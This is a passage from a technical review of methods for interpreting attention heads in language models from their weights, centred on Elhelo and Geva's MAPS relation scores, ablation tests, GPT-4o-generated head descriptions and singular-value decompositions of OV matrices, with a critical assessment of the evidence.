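| GPT-2 xl, Phi-2, Pythia 6.9B and 12B | 1 | 10 |
| Llama 3.1 8B and 70B | 3 | 25 |

The test for copying uses a smaller $k$ to make it stricter. Llama's $k$ is larger because its vocabulary is more than twice the size of GPT-2's and has more ways to write the same thing. Elhelo and Geva list 13 Llama tokens for "water", including "Wasser" and "agua", and five for GPT-2. The two models' settings are almost the same share of their vocabularies, about 0.02%.

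To score suppression, they replace $m_s$ with $-m_s$ and repeat the count. A head then scores highly if "Paris" is among the tokens it lowers most when it reads "France".

The formula starts from bare embeddings, but Elhelo and Geva used these only for Llama 3.1 70B. In the other five models, they passed each embedding through the first MLP layer, as Gould and colleagues did for successor heads, except when scoring heads in the first layer, which run before that MLP. They used bare embeddings for the 70B model because these gave "better results" there. That is a sensible reason, but it means the scores for that model reflect a choice made after seeing how each version performed.

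### What "implements" means at 15%

Elhelo and Geva count a head as implementing a relation if its score is at least 15%. Suppose an analyst has 20 country-capital pairs, and a head's table puts the right capital in the top ten for four of them. The head scores 20%, so it counts as implementing "country to capital", and three pairs would have been enough. For the other 16 countries, the right capital ranks below tenth, possibly far below, but the head gets the same label as one that puts all 20 capitals in the top ten.

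The label is quite strong evidence that the head's hits are not random, though it is a weak description of what the head can do. If the head ranked 50,000 tokens at random, a given capital would land in the top ten once in 5,000 tries, so four hits in 20 would be close to impossible. The measured success rate is still rough. If the 20 pairs are treated as a random sample of such pairs, a 95% interval for the true rate runs from about 8% to 42%, which includes values on both sides of the threshold.

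But random ranking is too easy a comparison. The embeddings of "France" and "Paris" resemble each other, so even a meaningless matrix might sometimes connect them. Elhelo and Geva drew one random matrix for each head, from a normal distribution with the average mean and standard deviation of the OV matrices in that head's layer, and scored these matrices the same way as the heads. In five of the six models, no random matrix reached 15% on any relation. In GPT-2 xl, 5 of 1,200 did, compared with 250 of the 1,200 trained heads. They say a lower threshold would also have passed this check, and that they chose 15% so that a head had to cover a substantial fraction of the pairs.

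The check rules out similarity between embeddings as the explanation, but it doesn't rule out that a head writes the names of capital cities in general whenever it reads a country. A GPT-2 head that gave the same ten capitals the highest scores for every country would score 10/43, or 0.23, and pass if all ten were in the list of 43 pairs. Such a head could reach 0.31 with Pythia's 32 pairs, and 0.56 with Llama's 45 pairs and a $k$ of 25. The problem is worse for relations with few possible answers. The "noun to pronoun" list has about 250 nouns but only a handful of pronouns, so a head that always promoted pronouns could get a nearly perfect score without distinguishing "mother" from "father". Comparison with a random matrix can't expose this, because a random matrix doesn't tend to write capitals or pronouns as a class. Scoring each head on shuffled pairs, such as France with Cairo, would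 expose it, but the paper reports no such control.

The objection mostly doesn't apply to high scores. The best country-to-capital heads in the two Pythia models score 0.97, three times what a head could get without distinguishing between countries. The letter relations provide another check, because "word to first letter" and "word to last letter" use the same number of words, and evidently the same words. A head that promoted letters indiscriminately should score about the same on both. In Llama 3.1 8B, the best first-letter score is 0.89 and the best last-letter score is 0.27, so the best first-letter head must be using the word it reads. But for a head that scores 0.2 on country to capital, it's unclear whether the label describes a mapping from each country to its capital or just a topic.

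The score also doesn't measure how large a head's effect is. Dividing all of a head's weights by 1,000 would leave every ranking and score unchanged, but the head would then contribute almost nothing to the logits. Elhelo and Geva's tests on real prompts are therefore needed to show that the high-scoring heads matter.

### The map of six models

The table below gives the highest score of any head for six of the relations, with the number of heads at or above the threshold in brackets. It covers the five models for which Elhelo and Geva report the highest scores.

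| Relation | GPT-2 xl | Pythia 6.9B | Pythia 12B | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name copying | 0.92 (71) | 0.96 (27) | 0.65 (23) | 0.71 (3) | 0.83 (14) |
| Country to capital | 0.98 (60) | 0.97 (26) | 0.97 (31) | 0.49 (5) | 0.87 (26) |
| Word to first letter | 0.32 (4) | 0.67 (13) | 0.75 (13) | 0.89 (15) | 0.95 (19) |
| Verb to past tense | 0.28 (15) | 0.81 (17) | 0.54 (28) | 0.73 (8) | 0.81 (18) |
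| Object to superclass | 0.43 (17) | 0.72 (11) | 0.74 (19) | 0.15 (0) | 0.52 (13) |
| Word to homophone | 0.02 (0) | 0.05 (0) | 0.07 (0) | 0.08 (0) | 0.16 (2) |

("Object to superclass" means pairs like tiger and animal. The best Llama 3.1 8B head falls just short of 15% before rounding.)

Few heads in any model link words that sound alike, such as "steal" and "steel", but dozens of heads in GPT-2 xl link countries to capitals. Llama 3.1 70B has over four times as many heads as GPT-2 xl but fewer than half as many that link countries to capitals. Elhelo and Geva stress that heads' scores for a relation usually spread over a wide range, and that a model rarely has only two or three heads that handle it. This makes it less likely that changing one head would be enough to edit a fact.

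In the four models whose maps they show in the main text, the classified heads are mostly in the middle and upper layers. The researchers suggest that early layers carry out operations that the output vocabulary can't express. As Zhang and colleagues explain, reading intermediate vectors through the unembedding matrix assumes that one matrix, trained on the final layer's output, can decode the whole model, and that assumption may fail in the early layers.

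**Heads with several labels.** Many heads implement relations from more than one category. They make up 38% of classified heads in GPT-2 xl, 29% in Phi-2, 20% in both Pythia models and 11% in both Llama models. Elhelo and Geva conclude that the share generally falls as models grow, and suggest that Llama 3.1 8B may be an exception because of its grouped-query attention. The evidence for an effect of size is weak, because the only two comparisons within a model family, Pythia 6.9B with 12B and Llama 8B with 70B, show no fall. The rest of the trend comes from comparing families that also differ in training data, tokeniser, the value of $k$ and the relations tested.

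These shares are also much lower than Kissane and colleagues' estimate that at least 90% of the heads in GPT-2 small are polysemantic. The results don't conflict, because MAPS can only find a second function if it is one of the 20 on the list, and a head that handles both capitals and languages counts only once, since both belong to the knowledge category.

Between 20% and 36% of the classified heads in each model suppress at least one relation. One head in Pythia 12B has a suppression score of 1.00 for name copying, where $k$ is 1. For essentially all of the 113 names tested, it suppresses the name it reads more than any other token in the vocabulary. Negative name movers therefore exist outside GPT-2 small, where Wang and colleagues found them. Some heads also suppress linguistic relations. Phi-2 has 47 heads that promote the comparative of an adjective ("bigger" for "big") and 29 that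 suppress it.

**Grouped heads.** In the Llama models, heads in the same group often implement the same relation, or one head suppresses what another promotes. The architecture makes this likely because heads in a group share a value matrix. They therefore extract the same 128 numbers from a position they attend to, and only their output matrices differ. If those numbers identify a country, every head in the group can use them to promote or suppress that country's capital. *What Does a Bias Head Measure?* (2026) gives an example from another model family that also groups its heads: Qwen-2.5-7B has 28 query heads per layer but only four sets of keys and values, so a score that ignored the output matrix would give only four different results per layer.

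Elhelo and Geva plot the scores for several relations in Llama 3.1 70B, Pythia 6.9B, Phi-2 and GPT-2 xl, and conclude that all four encode relations to similar degrees. They take this as support for the universality hypothesis, the idea that different networks learn similar features and mechanisms. The scores for country to capital do look alike in these models, but the plot leaves out Llama 3.1 8B, whose best head for that relation scores only 0.49. For word to first letter, the best scores range from 0.32 to 0.95. It is safer to conclude that all the models have heads for many of the same relations, but that the strength of those heads varies a good deal.

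### Heads that earlier studies had not named

Elhelo and Geva also checked MAPS on heads that researchers had already studied closely in GPT-2 small and GPT-2 medium, which were not among the six models. In GPT-2 small, MAPS labelled all three of Wang and colleagues' name movers as name copiers, and both of their negative name movers as suppressing names. Wang and colleagues had run much the same calculation on those heads, so this is more a consistency check than an independent success. In GPT-2 medium, MAPS found the heads that *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* describes as moving names or writing capitals. Elhelo and Geva left out five other heads that the earlier paper labels as movers in a figure without, as far as they could tell, explaining why.

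MAPS also found 25 heads in GPT-2 small and 46 in GPT-2 medium that do similar things and that, according to the main text, earlier work had not recognised. The appendix supports somewhat smaller claims. It lists 21 further name-copying heads in GPT-2 small, but Wang and colleagues had already identified six of these as "backup" heads, which take over when the main ones are gone, so 15 are new. The 46 in GPT-2 medium appears to be the sum of 31 name copiers and 15 capital heads, so any head in both groups would count twice. MAPS missed two of the known backup heads.

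To test whether the 15 new heads were false alarms or copied names in situations the earlier study didn't cover, Elhelo and Geva forced the heads to attend to the name and checked what they wrote. Across the 15, the results correlated at 0.94 with the scores from the weights, so these heads do copy names when they attend to them. Whether they attend to them depends on the prompt. Head 8.11, which scores 0.88 from its weights, promoted the name only 23% of the time on the prompt "This is a document about" followed by a name, but 92% of the time on a prompt that set up a pattern of repeated names ("John->John; Donna->Donna").

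That example is a good argument for MAPS, because an analyst who had tried only the first prompt would have concluded that head 8.11 has little to do with names. It also shows that a head's relation score can differ greatly from what the head does on a given text.

### Checking the scores against real outputs

Elhelo and Geva tested the scores more widely by running the models on four short templates, such as "This is a document about England" and "When I think about England I think about". They took each head's output at the last token of the name, multiplied it by the unembedding matrix and checked whether "London" was among the top $k$ tokens. Doing this for every pair gives a measured version of the relation score, and they computed how well the two scores correlate across all the heads in a model. They also repeated the measurement while forcing each head to attend only to the position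 it was writing at. Some results for Llama 3.1 8B:

| Relation | Attention forced to the word itself | Normal attention |
|---|---|---|
| Name copying | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Verb to past tense | 0.91 | 0.86 |
| Word to first letter | 0.90 | 0.78 |
| Country to capital | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Word to compound | 0.78 | 0.62 |
| Word to last letter | 0.67 | 0.36 |
| Product by company | 0.46 | 0.49 |
| Work to location | 0.44 | 0.45 |

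In the first column, the main source of error is that earlier layers have changed the vector the head reads. High values mean that the token embedding, after one MLP layer, is a fair substitute for that vector. This holds for most relations, even for heads many layers up, which was not obvious beforehand. The second column also includes the effect of the head attending to other words. This does little harm to name copying but a lot to mapping a word to its last letter. Elhelo and Geva suggest that some heads switch to a different operation depending on context.

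Correlations drop more under normal attention in some of the other models. In Pythia 6.9B, the correlation for copying falls from 0.88 with forced attention to 0.45 without it. For suppression, the correlation stays high for some relations and falls sharply for others. In Llama 3.1 8B, it falls only from 0.99 to 0.95 for names, but from 0.78 to 0.41 for first letters.

The low values at the bottom of the table may be due more to Llama 3.1 8B than to MAPS. The best head in that model scores only 0.18 on product by company and 0.10 on work to location, so the measured scores have little to correlate with. In GPT-2 xl, one head scores 0.65 on product by company, and the model's correlation for that relation is 0.96 with forced attention and 0.91 with normal attention.

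The high correlations also need careful interpretation. In Llama 3.1 8B, only 19 of the 1,024 heads have a country-to-capital score above zero. When nearly all heads score zero on one measure, a few strong heads can determine the correlation, so it could be 0.85 even if MAPS were quite wrong about the weak heads. The paper's tiny p-values don't rule this out. A correlation also doesn't show that the two scores are equal, since it would still be perfect if every head promoted the right capital half as often on real prompts as its weights imply. And because the measurement on prompts counts hits among the top $k$ in the same way, a head that writes capitals indiscriminately could score high on both measures.

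### Removing the heads

The second test is causal. For each of 13 relations, Elhelo and Geva wrote a prompt that requires the model to use the relation, such as "The capital of France is", and kept the relation if the model got at least 10% of the answers right. They ranked the heads by relation score and set the output of the top head to zero, then the outputs of the top two, and so on. They stopped when accuracy reached zero, when no heads with a positive score remained, or when they had zeroed 150 heads (250 for Llama 3.1 70B). They zeroed outputs only at the last position of the prompt, where the model makes its prediction.

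They made two comparisons. In one, they removed the same number of randomly chosen other heads, repeated this five times, and averaged the results. In the other, they removed the relation's heads and tested the model on up to five tasks that depend on other relations. They chose these control tasks so that fewer than 15% of the removed heads also served them, and the model was about as accurate on them as on the target task before the removal.

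| Model and relation | Heads removed | Accuracy before | Relation heads removed | Random heads removed | Control tasks, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 12B, country to capital | 75 | 0.97 | 0.00 | 0.95 | 0.89, 0.90 |
| Pythia 12B, adjective to comparative | 150 | 0.91 | 0.20 | 0.82 | 0.92, 0.63 |
| Pythia 12B, copying | 150 | 1.00 | 0.68 | 1.00 | 0.95, 0.88 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, country to capital | 19 | 0.89 | 0.22 | 0.91 | 0.87, 0.87 |
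| Llama 3.1 8B, word to first letter | 150 | 1.00 | 0.02 | 1.00 | 0.96, 0.67 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, English to Spanish | 54 | 0.94 | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.95, 0.97 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, country to capital | 118 | 0.84 | 0.29 | 0.85 | 0.93, 0.94 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, country to language | 133 | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.96 | 0.92, 0.92 |

In the first row, Pythia 12B gets every capital in the test wrong once the relation's heads are removed, but it does as well as before on the control tasks. Removing 75 random heads instead barely lowers its accuracy on capitals. In all ten Pythia 12B relations, removing the relation's heads cut accuracy by at least 32% of its starting value, compared with at most 13% for random heads. MAPS picked these heads without running the model, so this is the best evidence that relation scores identify something the model uses.

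The effects are often smaller in the Llama models, and sometimes absent. Llama 3.1 8B translated English words into Spanish slightly better without its 54 highest-scoring heads. Both Llama models matched nouns to pronouns as accurately as before. The prompt may partly explain this last result, because its five worked examples between them contain "she", "he", "they" and "it". The model could pick the answer from the prompt without any head that maps nouns to pronouns. Still, Elhelo and Geva report that the losses were larger than in both comparisons for nine of 11 relations.

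A small effect doesn't prove that the removed heads had no role. *HydraHead* (2026), a study that selects heads by their importance, notes that removing one head understates its role when a backup head compensates. Removing dozens of heads at once should reduce this problem, but only if the backups are among them. Larger models may also have more redundancy. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) found that removing heads involved in resolving ambiguous words did about 30 times more damage in a model with 14 million weights than in one with 410 million. One possible explanation it gives is that the larger model, with 16 times as many heads, has more heads with overlapping functions. The number of heads can't fully explain the MAPS results, though, because Llama 3.1 8B has as many heads as Pythia 6.9B, where the effects are large.

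The large effects are also hard to interpret, because the test removes heads in bulk, including many that don't meet the 15% threshold. Only 31 heads in Pythia 12B implement country to capital, but Elhelo and Geva had removed 75 when accuracy reached zero. For Llama 3.1 8B, the figures are 5 and 19. So the result supports the ranking as a whole more than the label on any particular head, and it can't show that 15% is the right threshold. Removing 150 heads also takes away about 15% of the heads in a model like Llama 3.1 8B at the position where it makes its prediction, and performance on some control tasks drops considerably.

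Random heads are also an imperfect comparison, because they come from throughout the model, while the relation heads are mostly in the middle and upper layers. A stricter comparison would match the two groups by layer and by the size of what they write. The control tasks partly make up for this, since they involve the same heads and mostly show much smaller losses. But some relations have no control task, including four in Pythia 6.9B.

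A more fundamental problem is that ablation can show that the model needs these heads for the task without showing that it needs them for the reason given by the table. An earlier layer might already have added "Paris" to the vector at the position of "France". A head that only copied "Paris" forward would then be just as necessary as one that turned "France" into "Paris" itself. Telling the two apart requires checking what the head reads on the task prompt, which neither the relation score nor the ablation measures.

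### Names of more than one token

MAPS can't directly score words that take several tokens, as most names and phrases do. Elhelo and Geva tested whether heads' scores on single-token words predict what they do with longer ones. For 11 relations, they built new lists in which the source word takes several tokens. They ran GPT-2 xl and the two Pythia models on "This is a document about" followed by the source word, and measured the heads' outputs at the word's last token. They correlated these measurements with the original single-token scores.

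In 53 of 64 combinations of model, relation and attention setting, the correlation was higher than the single-token value or at most 0.05 below it. In the other 11, it fell by at most 0.13 and stayed at 0.63 or above. For example, the correlation for country to capital in Pythia 12B with forced attention was 0.94 for single-token country names and 0.93 for multi-token ones. Presumably, earlier layers have already gathered the parts of the name at its last token, in a form close enough to that of a single-token name for the head to read it.

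That is encouraging, but some of the cases that got no worse were already poor. For word to last letter in Pythia 12B with normal attention, the correlation goes from 0.11 to 0.09, which counts as one of the 53. The test also lengthens only the source words, not the answers, and a capital whose name takes several tokens has no column in the table. An analyst could use the name's first token, but couldn't then distinguish between names that start with the same one. The experiment didn't include Llama models, on which MAPS performed worst in the ablation test.

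### Operations that a relation score misses

Elhelo and Geva acknowledge that MAPS leaves out the QK matrix and the bias terms, and that it covers the early layers poorly. They also note that it can express an operation only as pairs of tokens, so they expect it to miss idioms and anything that depends on position. Another limit is that a relation score covers only the relations the analyst thought to test. Elhelo and Geva address that with a second method, which starts from the head instead of from a list of relations.

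Some heads help with a relation without promoting its answers. *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (2026) decoded head outputs on prompts like "What company makes the Game Boy Advance? It's". Several heads wrote words such as "companies", "organization" and the Chinese for "company", not "Nintendo". These heads seem to identify what kind of answer the question needs. A head that only identified the kind of answer would have a product-by-company score of zero, though the model might well depend on it.

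The top-$k$ rule can also miss contributions that matter only in combination. An article in the Transformer Circuits Thread, an online interpretability journal, splits a prediction into contributions from the current input, from attention and from the MLP. Each of the three gives its highest score to a different wrong token, but the right token, "E", ranks first overall because all three score it fairly high. Similarly, a head that ranked the right capital 30th for every country would score zero in GPT-2 xl, but a few such heads with different mistakes could together rank it first.

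Other researchers score heads only by running the model. *Head Pursuit* ranks heads by their relevance to a target concept, using activations from many samples. *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models* (2026) measures what each head adds at the position where the model recalls a relation, and splits that contribution by source token. Such a measurement includes the attention weights, so it can show that a head did write "Paris" on a given prompt, not just that it would if it attended to "France". However, the results depend on the prompts. *What Does a Bias Head Measure?* compared head scores from prompts that ask for a direct answer with scores from prompts that ask for step-by-step reasoning, and found a correlation of only 0.29 to 0.49 in Qwen. That estimate relies on just nine examples of step-by-step reasoning, so it is weak evidence, but it is consistent with the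 behaviour of head 8.11.

*Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (2026) argues formally that a score based only on attention patterns must rate two heads equally if they attend to the same positions. This holds even if their output matrices differ, so that one writes the answer and the other writes something irrelevant. MAPS has the opposite limitation, since it ignores where the heads attend.

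As of October 2026, no one appears to have independently replicated MAPS or critiqued it in detail. The evidence for its scores therefore comes almost entirely from Elhelo and Geva's own tests on models released in 2024 or earlier.

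## Finding a head's operations without naming them first

A relation score can only find operations that an analyst thought to list. If a head turns "week" into "month" and "months" into "year", but nobody listed those pairs, the head may score zero on every relation and appear to do nothing. Researchers have therefore also tried to start from the head and work out what it does. They can list the tokens that its OV matrix transforms most strongly, or split the matrix into separate reading and writing directions. They can also describe the vectors that the head writes on real text instead of analysing its weights.

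### The tokens a head transforms most strongly

The shortcut of sorting all the entries of the token table $M$ and reading the top of the list, as Dar and colleagues did, favours tokens with long embeddings. In the six-token example, "Japan" would top the list if its embedding were ten times as long as the others, even though the head amplifies it least of the countries.

Elhelo and Geva therefore choose the input tokens first, and only then look at what the head maps them to. They rank each token $t$ by the ratio

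$$\rho_t = \frac{\lVert e_t W_{OV} \rVert}{\lVert e_t \rVert}$$

where $e_t$ is the token's embedding and the double bars stand for a vector's length. The ratio compares the vector's length after and before the OV matrix acts on it. It is large if the head responds strongly to the token and close to zero if the head ignores it. The length of the embedding cancels out.

In the six-token example, the embedding of "France" has length 1, and the head turns it into a vector of length 3 that points at "Paris". The ratio of output length to input length is therefore 3 for France. It is 2 for Egypt, 1 for Japan and 0 for the three capitals. An analyst who takes the top three tokens and the highest entry in each of their rows correctly gets "France: Paris", "Egypt: Cairo" and "Japan: Tokyo". Making the embedding of "Japan" ten times as long would not change its ratio. The six-token copying head has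 the same ratios, but its list would read "France: France" and so on. The analyst therefore uses the ratios to choose which rows of the table to read, and the entries in those rows to tell what the head does.

Elhelo and Geva call the pairs found in this way salient mappings. For heads in GPT-2 xl, they compared these with the highest entries of the whole table and found an average Jaccard similarity of 0.01, which is the number of shared pairs divided by the number of distinct pairs across both sets. Two sets of 150 pairs with this similarity would share about three. The choice of ranking therefore largely determines which pairs are found, though the comparison can't show which ranking describes the head better.

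The ratio has its own weaknesses. It measures the length of what the head writes to the residual stream, not the effect on the logits. A head that writes mainly for later heads to read could have strongly salient tokens with meaningless targets. The ratio also leaves out the QK matrix, so a token can rank first even if the head never attends to it.

### Descriptions written by a language model

Elhelo and Geva automated the last step. For each head, they took the 30 tokens with the highest ratios and the five highest-scoring targets for each. They gave the list to OpenAI's GPT-4o and asked for one sentence on what the input strings have in common and one on the clearest pattern in the mappings. They instructed the model to write "Unclear" if it found no pattern.

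They did this for all 2,224 heads of GPT-2 xl and Pythia 6.9B, and GPT-4o described a pattern for 62% of them. The share was 60% to 96% per layer in the middle and upper layers, but only 20% to 60% in the early and last ones. Some of the heads do things that none of the 20 predefined relations would have caught:

| Head | Some of its salient mappings | Gist of GPT-4o's description |
|---|---|---|
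| Pythia 6.9B, 15.3 | Roosevelt: 1943, 1941; Napoleon: 1800; Confederate: 1863, 1864 | Historical figures and terms to relevant years |
| Pythia 6.9B, 16.1 | inhib: inhibition; resil: resilience; salvage: saving | Truncated words to full or related words |
| Pythia 6.9B, 16.11 | week: month; months: year; years: decade | Time periods to longer ones |
| Pythia 6.9B, 22.13 | retinal: eye; ACL: knee; psori: skin | Medical terms to related medical terms |
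| GPT-2 xl, 26.2 | Jedi: lightsaber; Klingon: starship | Science fiction and fantasy terms to others from the same or related worlds |

The description of head 22.13 is correct but imprecise, because most of the head's mappings go from a medical term to the relevant body part. Elhelo and Geva examined 107 heads with patterns. Of these, 38% had semantic patterns, such as the one for time periods, 36% had algorithmic patterns, such as capitalising a word, and 26% had linguistic patterns, such as completing part of a word.

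Five graduate students then checked the descriptions for 272 heads, counting a pattern as visible if it covered at least 20 of the 30 mappings. GPT-4o was right about whether there was a pattern in 80% of cases. In 87% of its errors, it had described a pattern that the students could not see. It described a pattern for 95% of the heads that had a visible one, and the students rated fewer than 2% of its descriptions "poor".

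These figures allow a rough estimate of how far the 62% is too high. GPT-4o must have invented a pattern for about 17% of the sampled heads and overlooked one for about 3%. If the overlooked patterns are 5% of the visible ones, only about half of the heads had a visible pattern, and about a quarter of the descriptions were for heads without one. An analyst should treat each description as a guess to check against the list.

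Even the students' judgement may be too generous. They could see GPT-4o's description when they decided whether a pattern existed, which could easily have led them to see one. Bolukbasi and colleagues found that people see themes in the top examples of random directions about as often as in those of real units. Elhelo and Geva used random matrices to test their relation scores, but they don't report running the description pipeline on such matrices, which would show how often GPT-4o finds patterns in noise. They also tested only whether a description fits the list, not whether the head does the same thing on running text.

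The method can easily miss a second function. Thirty tokens are about 0.06% of a vocabulary of 50,000, so if a head maps countries to capitals strongly and verbs to past tenses a little less strongly, country names could fill all 30 places. The prompt also calls for a single sentence on the clearest pattern, so even a mixed list would tend to produce one description. This is a serious drawback if most heads have several functions.

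The ratios can also show how specialised a head is, without any description. Elhelo and Geva computed them for the whole vocabulary and measured their skew, or how far a few tokens stand out from the rest. They also counted how many different tokens rank first in at least one row of the table. In both models, the skew rises and then drops sharply within the early layers, then stays fairly level. The number of different top-ranked tokens mostly falls from layer to layer, with a slight rise at the end. Elhelo and Geva suggest that early heads act on a few specific inputs, while later heads map many inputs to a small set of outputs.

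### Splitting a head into reading and writing directions

One can always write an OV matrix as a sum of terms that each pair a reading direction with a writing direction, but infinitely many such sums give the same matrix. Singular value decomposition selects one by requiring all the reading directions to be at right angles to one another, and all the writing directions too:

$$W_{OV} = \sum_i \sigma_i\, u_i^{\top} v_i$$

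Here $u_i$ and $v_i$ are row vectors of length 1, and the singular values $\sigma_i$ are positive numbers in descending order. When a head attends fully to a position with vector $x$, it writes

$$x\, W_{OV} = \sum_i \sigma_i\, (x \cdot u_i)\, v_i$$

The dot product measures how much of the reading direction $u_i$ is present in $x$. The head multiplies that amount by $\sigma_i$ and writes the result along $v_i$. If the dot product is negative, the head subtracts a multiple of $v_i$, so each pair has a positive and a negative side that may need separate descriptions. An analyst can describe a writing direction by multiplying it by the unembedding matrix and reading off the top tokens, and a reading direction by finding the token embeddings that have the largest dot products with it.

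The six-token country head splits cleanly into three read-write pairs, with singular values 3, 2 and 1. The first pair reads "France" and writes "Paris", the second reads "Egypt" and writes "Cairo", and the third reads "Japan" and writes "Tokyo". The copying head has the same singular values, but its first pair reads "France" and writes "France". Since singular values only measure how strongly a head acts along each pair, we have to look at the pairs to see what it does.

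Singular values and the ratio $\rho_t$ are closely connected. Because the writing directions are at right angles, the squared length of the head's output is a simple sum, which gives

$$\rho_t^2 = \sum_i \sigma_i^2 \cos^2(e_t, u_i)$$

A token therefore gets a high ratio if its embedding points along reading directions with large singular values, and no ratio can exceed the largest singular value. *Rethinking Contextualization by Reinterpreting Attention Head Channels* (Cho, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses the same kind of sum to measure how strongly a head writes what it reads. The decomposition separates the directions over which the ratio sums a token's response, so a head's second function could have its own direction even if its tokens never reach the top 30.

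Reading the vocabulary off singular vectors goes back to Millidge and Black's 2022 post, *The Singular Value Decompositions of Transformer Weight Matrices Are Highly Interpretable*. By Elhelo and Geva's account, they projected the singular vectors of attention heads and MLP matrices onto the vocabulary and had a language model interpret the resulting tokens. Elhelo and Geva object that this leaves out the mapping from inputs to outputs. Someone who saw only the country head's writing directions would see "Paris", "Cairo" and "Tokyo". They would know that the head writes capitals, but not whether it does so in response to countries, landmarks or the capitals themselves.

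That objection holds against reading the vectors one at a time, but not against the decomposition itself. The formula pairs each $u_i$ with a $v_i$, and together the pairs contain everything in the OV matrix, so describing both vectors in each pair preserves the mapping. The greater difficulty is that the pairs may not correspond to anything the model uses as a unit.

The six-token head seems to divide naturally only because its three strengths differ. If all three were 2, the following two pairs would be just as valid as "France to Paris" and "Egypt to Cairo":

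- one that reads France plus Egypt and writes Paris plus Cairo
- one that reads France minus Egypt and writes Paris minus Cairo

Each sum or difference is scaled to length 1. For the input "France", the Cairo parts cancel and the head writes "Paris" with strength 2. Both descriptions give the same outputs for every input, but the second pair looks like a strange opposition between two cities. When singular values are close but not equal, a small change in the weights can rotate the directions in the same way. The decomposition separates functions by strength and by keeping their directions at right angles, without regard to meaning. The salient mappings avoid this problem because they start from actual tokens.

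### Several directions within one GPT-2 head

In *Beyond Components*, Ahmad, Joshi and Modi (2025) tested whether singular directions correspond to separate functions in GPT-2 small. They decomposed the QK, OV and MLP matrices with the biases included, which gives each OV matrix 65 directions instead of 64. They then learned a mask between 0 and 1 for each direction. A mask of 1 keeps what the model computes along that direction on the real prompt, and a mask of 0 replaces it with what the model computes on an altered prompt with a different answer. Training pushed the masks towards zero while keeping the model's predictions close to the original ones. The directions come from the weights, but finding which ones matter requires running the model on a task.

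On the names task that Wang and colleagues studied, about 9% of the directions were enough for 70% accuracy, compared with 79% for the full model. On a pronoun task, with prompts such as "So David is a really great friend, isn't", about 3% of the directions gave 75% accuracy, compared with 77% for the full model. The results were weaker on a task that asks for a year later than a given one, where the masked model's exact-match score was only 0.33. Many years are correct answers on this task, though, so an answer that doesn't match can still be correct. Ahmad and colleagues report that on all three tasks, the learned selection reproduced the model's predictions much better than a selection of the largest singular values did.

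The pronoun task gives the clearest evidence about what OV directions do. The table lists four directions, with the average value of the dot product that controls each one:

| Head and direction | Singular value | Top tokens it writes | Average on "he" prompts | Average on "she" prompts | Mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.7, first | 9.23 | their, they | −0.33 | −0.17 | 1.00 |
| 9.7, second | 8.87 | his, he, himself | 0.12 | −0.45 | 1.00 |
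| 10.9, first | 9.15 | her, she, herself | −0.27 | 0.65 | 1.00 |
| 11.7, first | 22.07 | herself, her, she | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.00001 |

Head 9.7 has one direction for "they" and another for "he", and the model uses both on this task. The "he" direction does most of its work in reverse, because on "she" prompts the head subtracts masculine pronouns more strongly than it adds them on "he" prompts. Treating the head as a single unit would hide this. Still, writing "he" and writing "they" are closely related jobs. The example shows that a head can control several outputs separately, which is less than showing that it carries out unrelated functions. (The functions that Ahmad and colleagues name for head 9.6, a name mover, concern its QK matrix.)

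A large singular value doesn't mean that a direction matters for the task. The first direction of head 11.7 has by far the largest value in the table and writes feminine pronouns, but it responds almost equally to both kinds of prompt. It therefore can't help the model distinguish them, and the learned mask removes it. An analyst working from the weights alone would probably have picked this direction to study. A singular value measures how strongly a head would respond to an input that matches the reading direction, but not whether such inputs occur or vary in a way that matters for the task.

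To test whether the directions affect predictions, Ahmad and colleagues replaced the dot product for each gender direction with its average on prompts of the other gender. They added the resulting change to the residual stream at the end of the model. This switched 83.5% of "he" predictions to "she", but only 4.7% of "she" predictions to "he". When they doubled the change, the figures rose to 100% and 67%. When they multiplied it by five, nearly all predictions of either pronoun switched to the other.

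They describe the result as flipping predictions "with perfect accuracy", but this is true only of the amplified versions, which are weak evidence. The directions write pronouns, so adding enough of one will change which pronoun the model ranks first, whether or not the model normally relies on that direction. The unamplified result is more informative. These directions explain most of the model's choice of "he", but for "she" they narrow the gap between the two pronouns from 2.84 to 1.01 logits and seldom reverse it. Either other parts of the model must contribute to "she", or the selection missed some of the directions that do.

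### Naming directions automatically

Ahmad and colleagues interpreted their directions by hand. Two studies from 2026 automate this step, one for an image model and one for language models.

*From Weights to Concepts* (Gentile, Dall'Asen and colleagues, 2026) studies CLIP, which maps images and captions into a shared space. This lets an analyst compare a head's writing directions with the vectors of whole phrases, not just single tokens. The simplest approach is to list the phrases closest to each direction. Gentile and colleagues found that such lists are coherent but incomplete. For instance, the list for a direction that stands for a red apple may capture only "red" or only "apple".

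They therefore rebuild each direction as a weighted sum of a few phrases. The method adds one phrase at a time, choosing the one that best explains what is still missing, with a bonus for phrases that resemble those already in the sum. In the last four layers of one CLIP model, it produced descriptions like these:

| Layer and head | First few phrases for one writing direction |
|---|---|
| 23, head 8 | pink red, red telephone, scarlet reds |
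| 22, head 7 | late december, winterwear, barren trees in winter |
| 20, head 4 | two girls, doublepack, two combatants, comedy duos |

The last row is impressive, since those phrases have little in common except the number two. But one should be careful about taking the coherence of these lists as evidence, because the bonus makes the method prefer phrases that go together, even for a direction that mixes several things. Without the bonus, the phrases reconstructed the directions well but were more disjointed. No version reconstructed every direction fully, even with 50 phrases, which Gentile and colleagues attribute to content that does not correspond to any concept.

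Better evidence comes from editing the model. One test used bird photographs with misleading backgrounds, such as water behind a land bird. A language model read the phrase lists and picked the directions related to background. Setting the singular values of those directions to zero raised accuracy from 73.5% to 82.7% overall, and from 47.9% to 70.6% on the worst-affected group of images. Removing the same number of randomly chosen directions lowered both figures slightly. The descriptions must therefore be roughly right for many of the directions the language model picked.

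Other edits had much smaller effects. Rescaling directions by their relevance to a task improved accuracy on three image collections by between 0.3 and 1.0 percentage points. Suppressing directions linked to nudity and violence hardly changed how often an unsafe caption retrieved a safe image (29.3% before and 29.5% after), while a model trained for the purpose reached 46.3%. The unwanted content may be spread over too many directions, or the descriptions may have missed the relevant ones.

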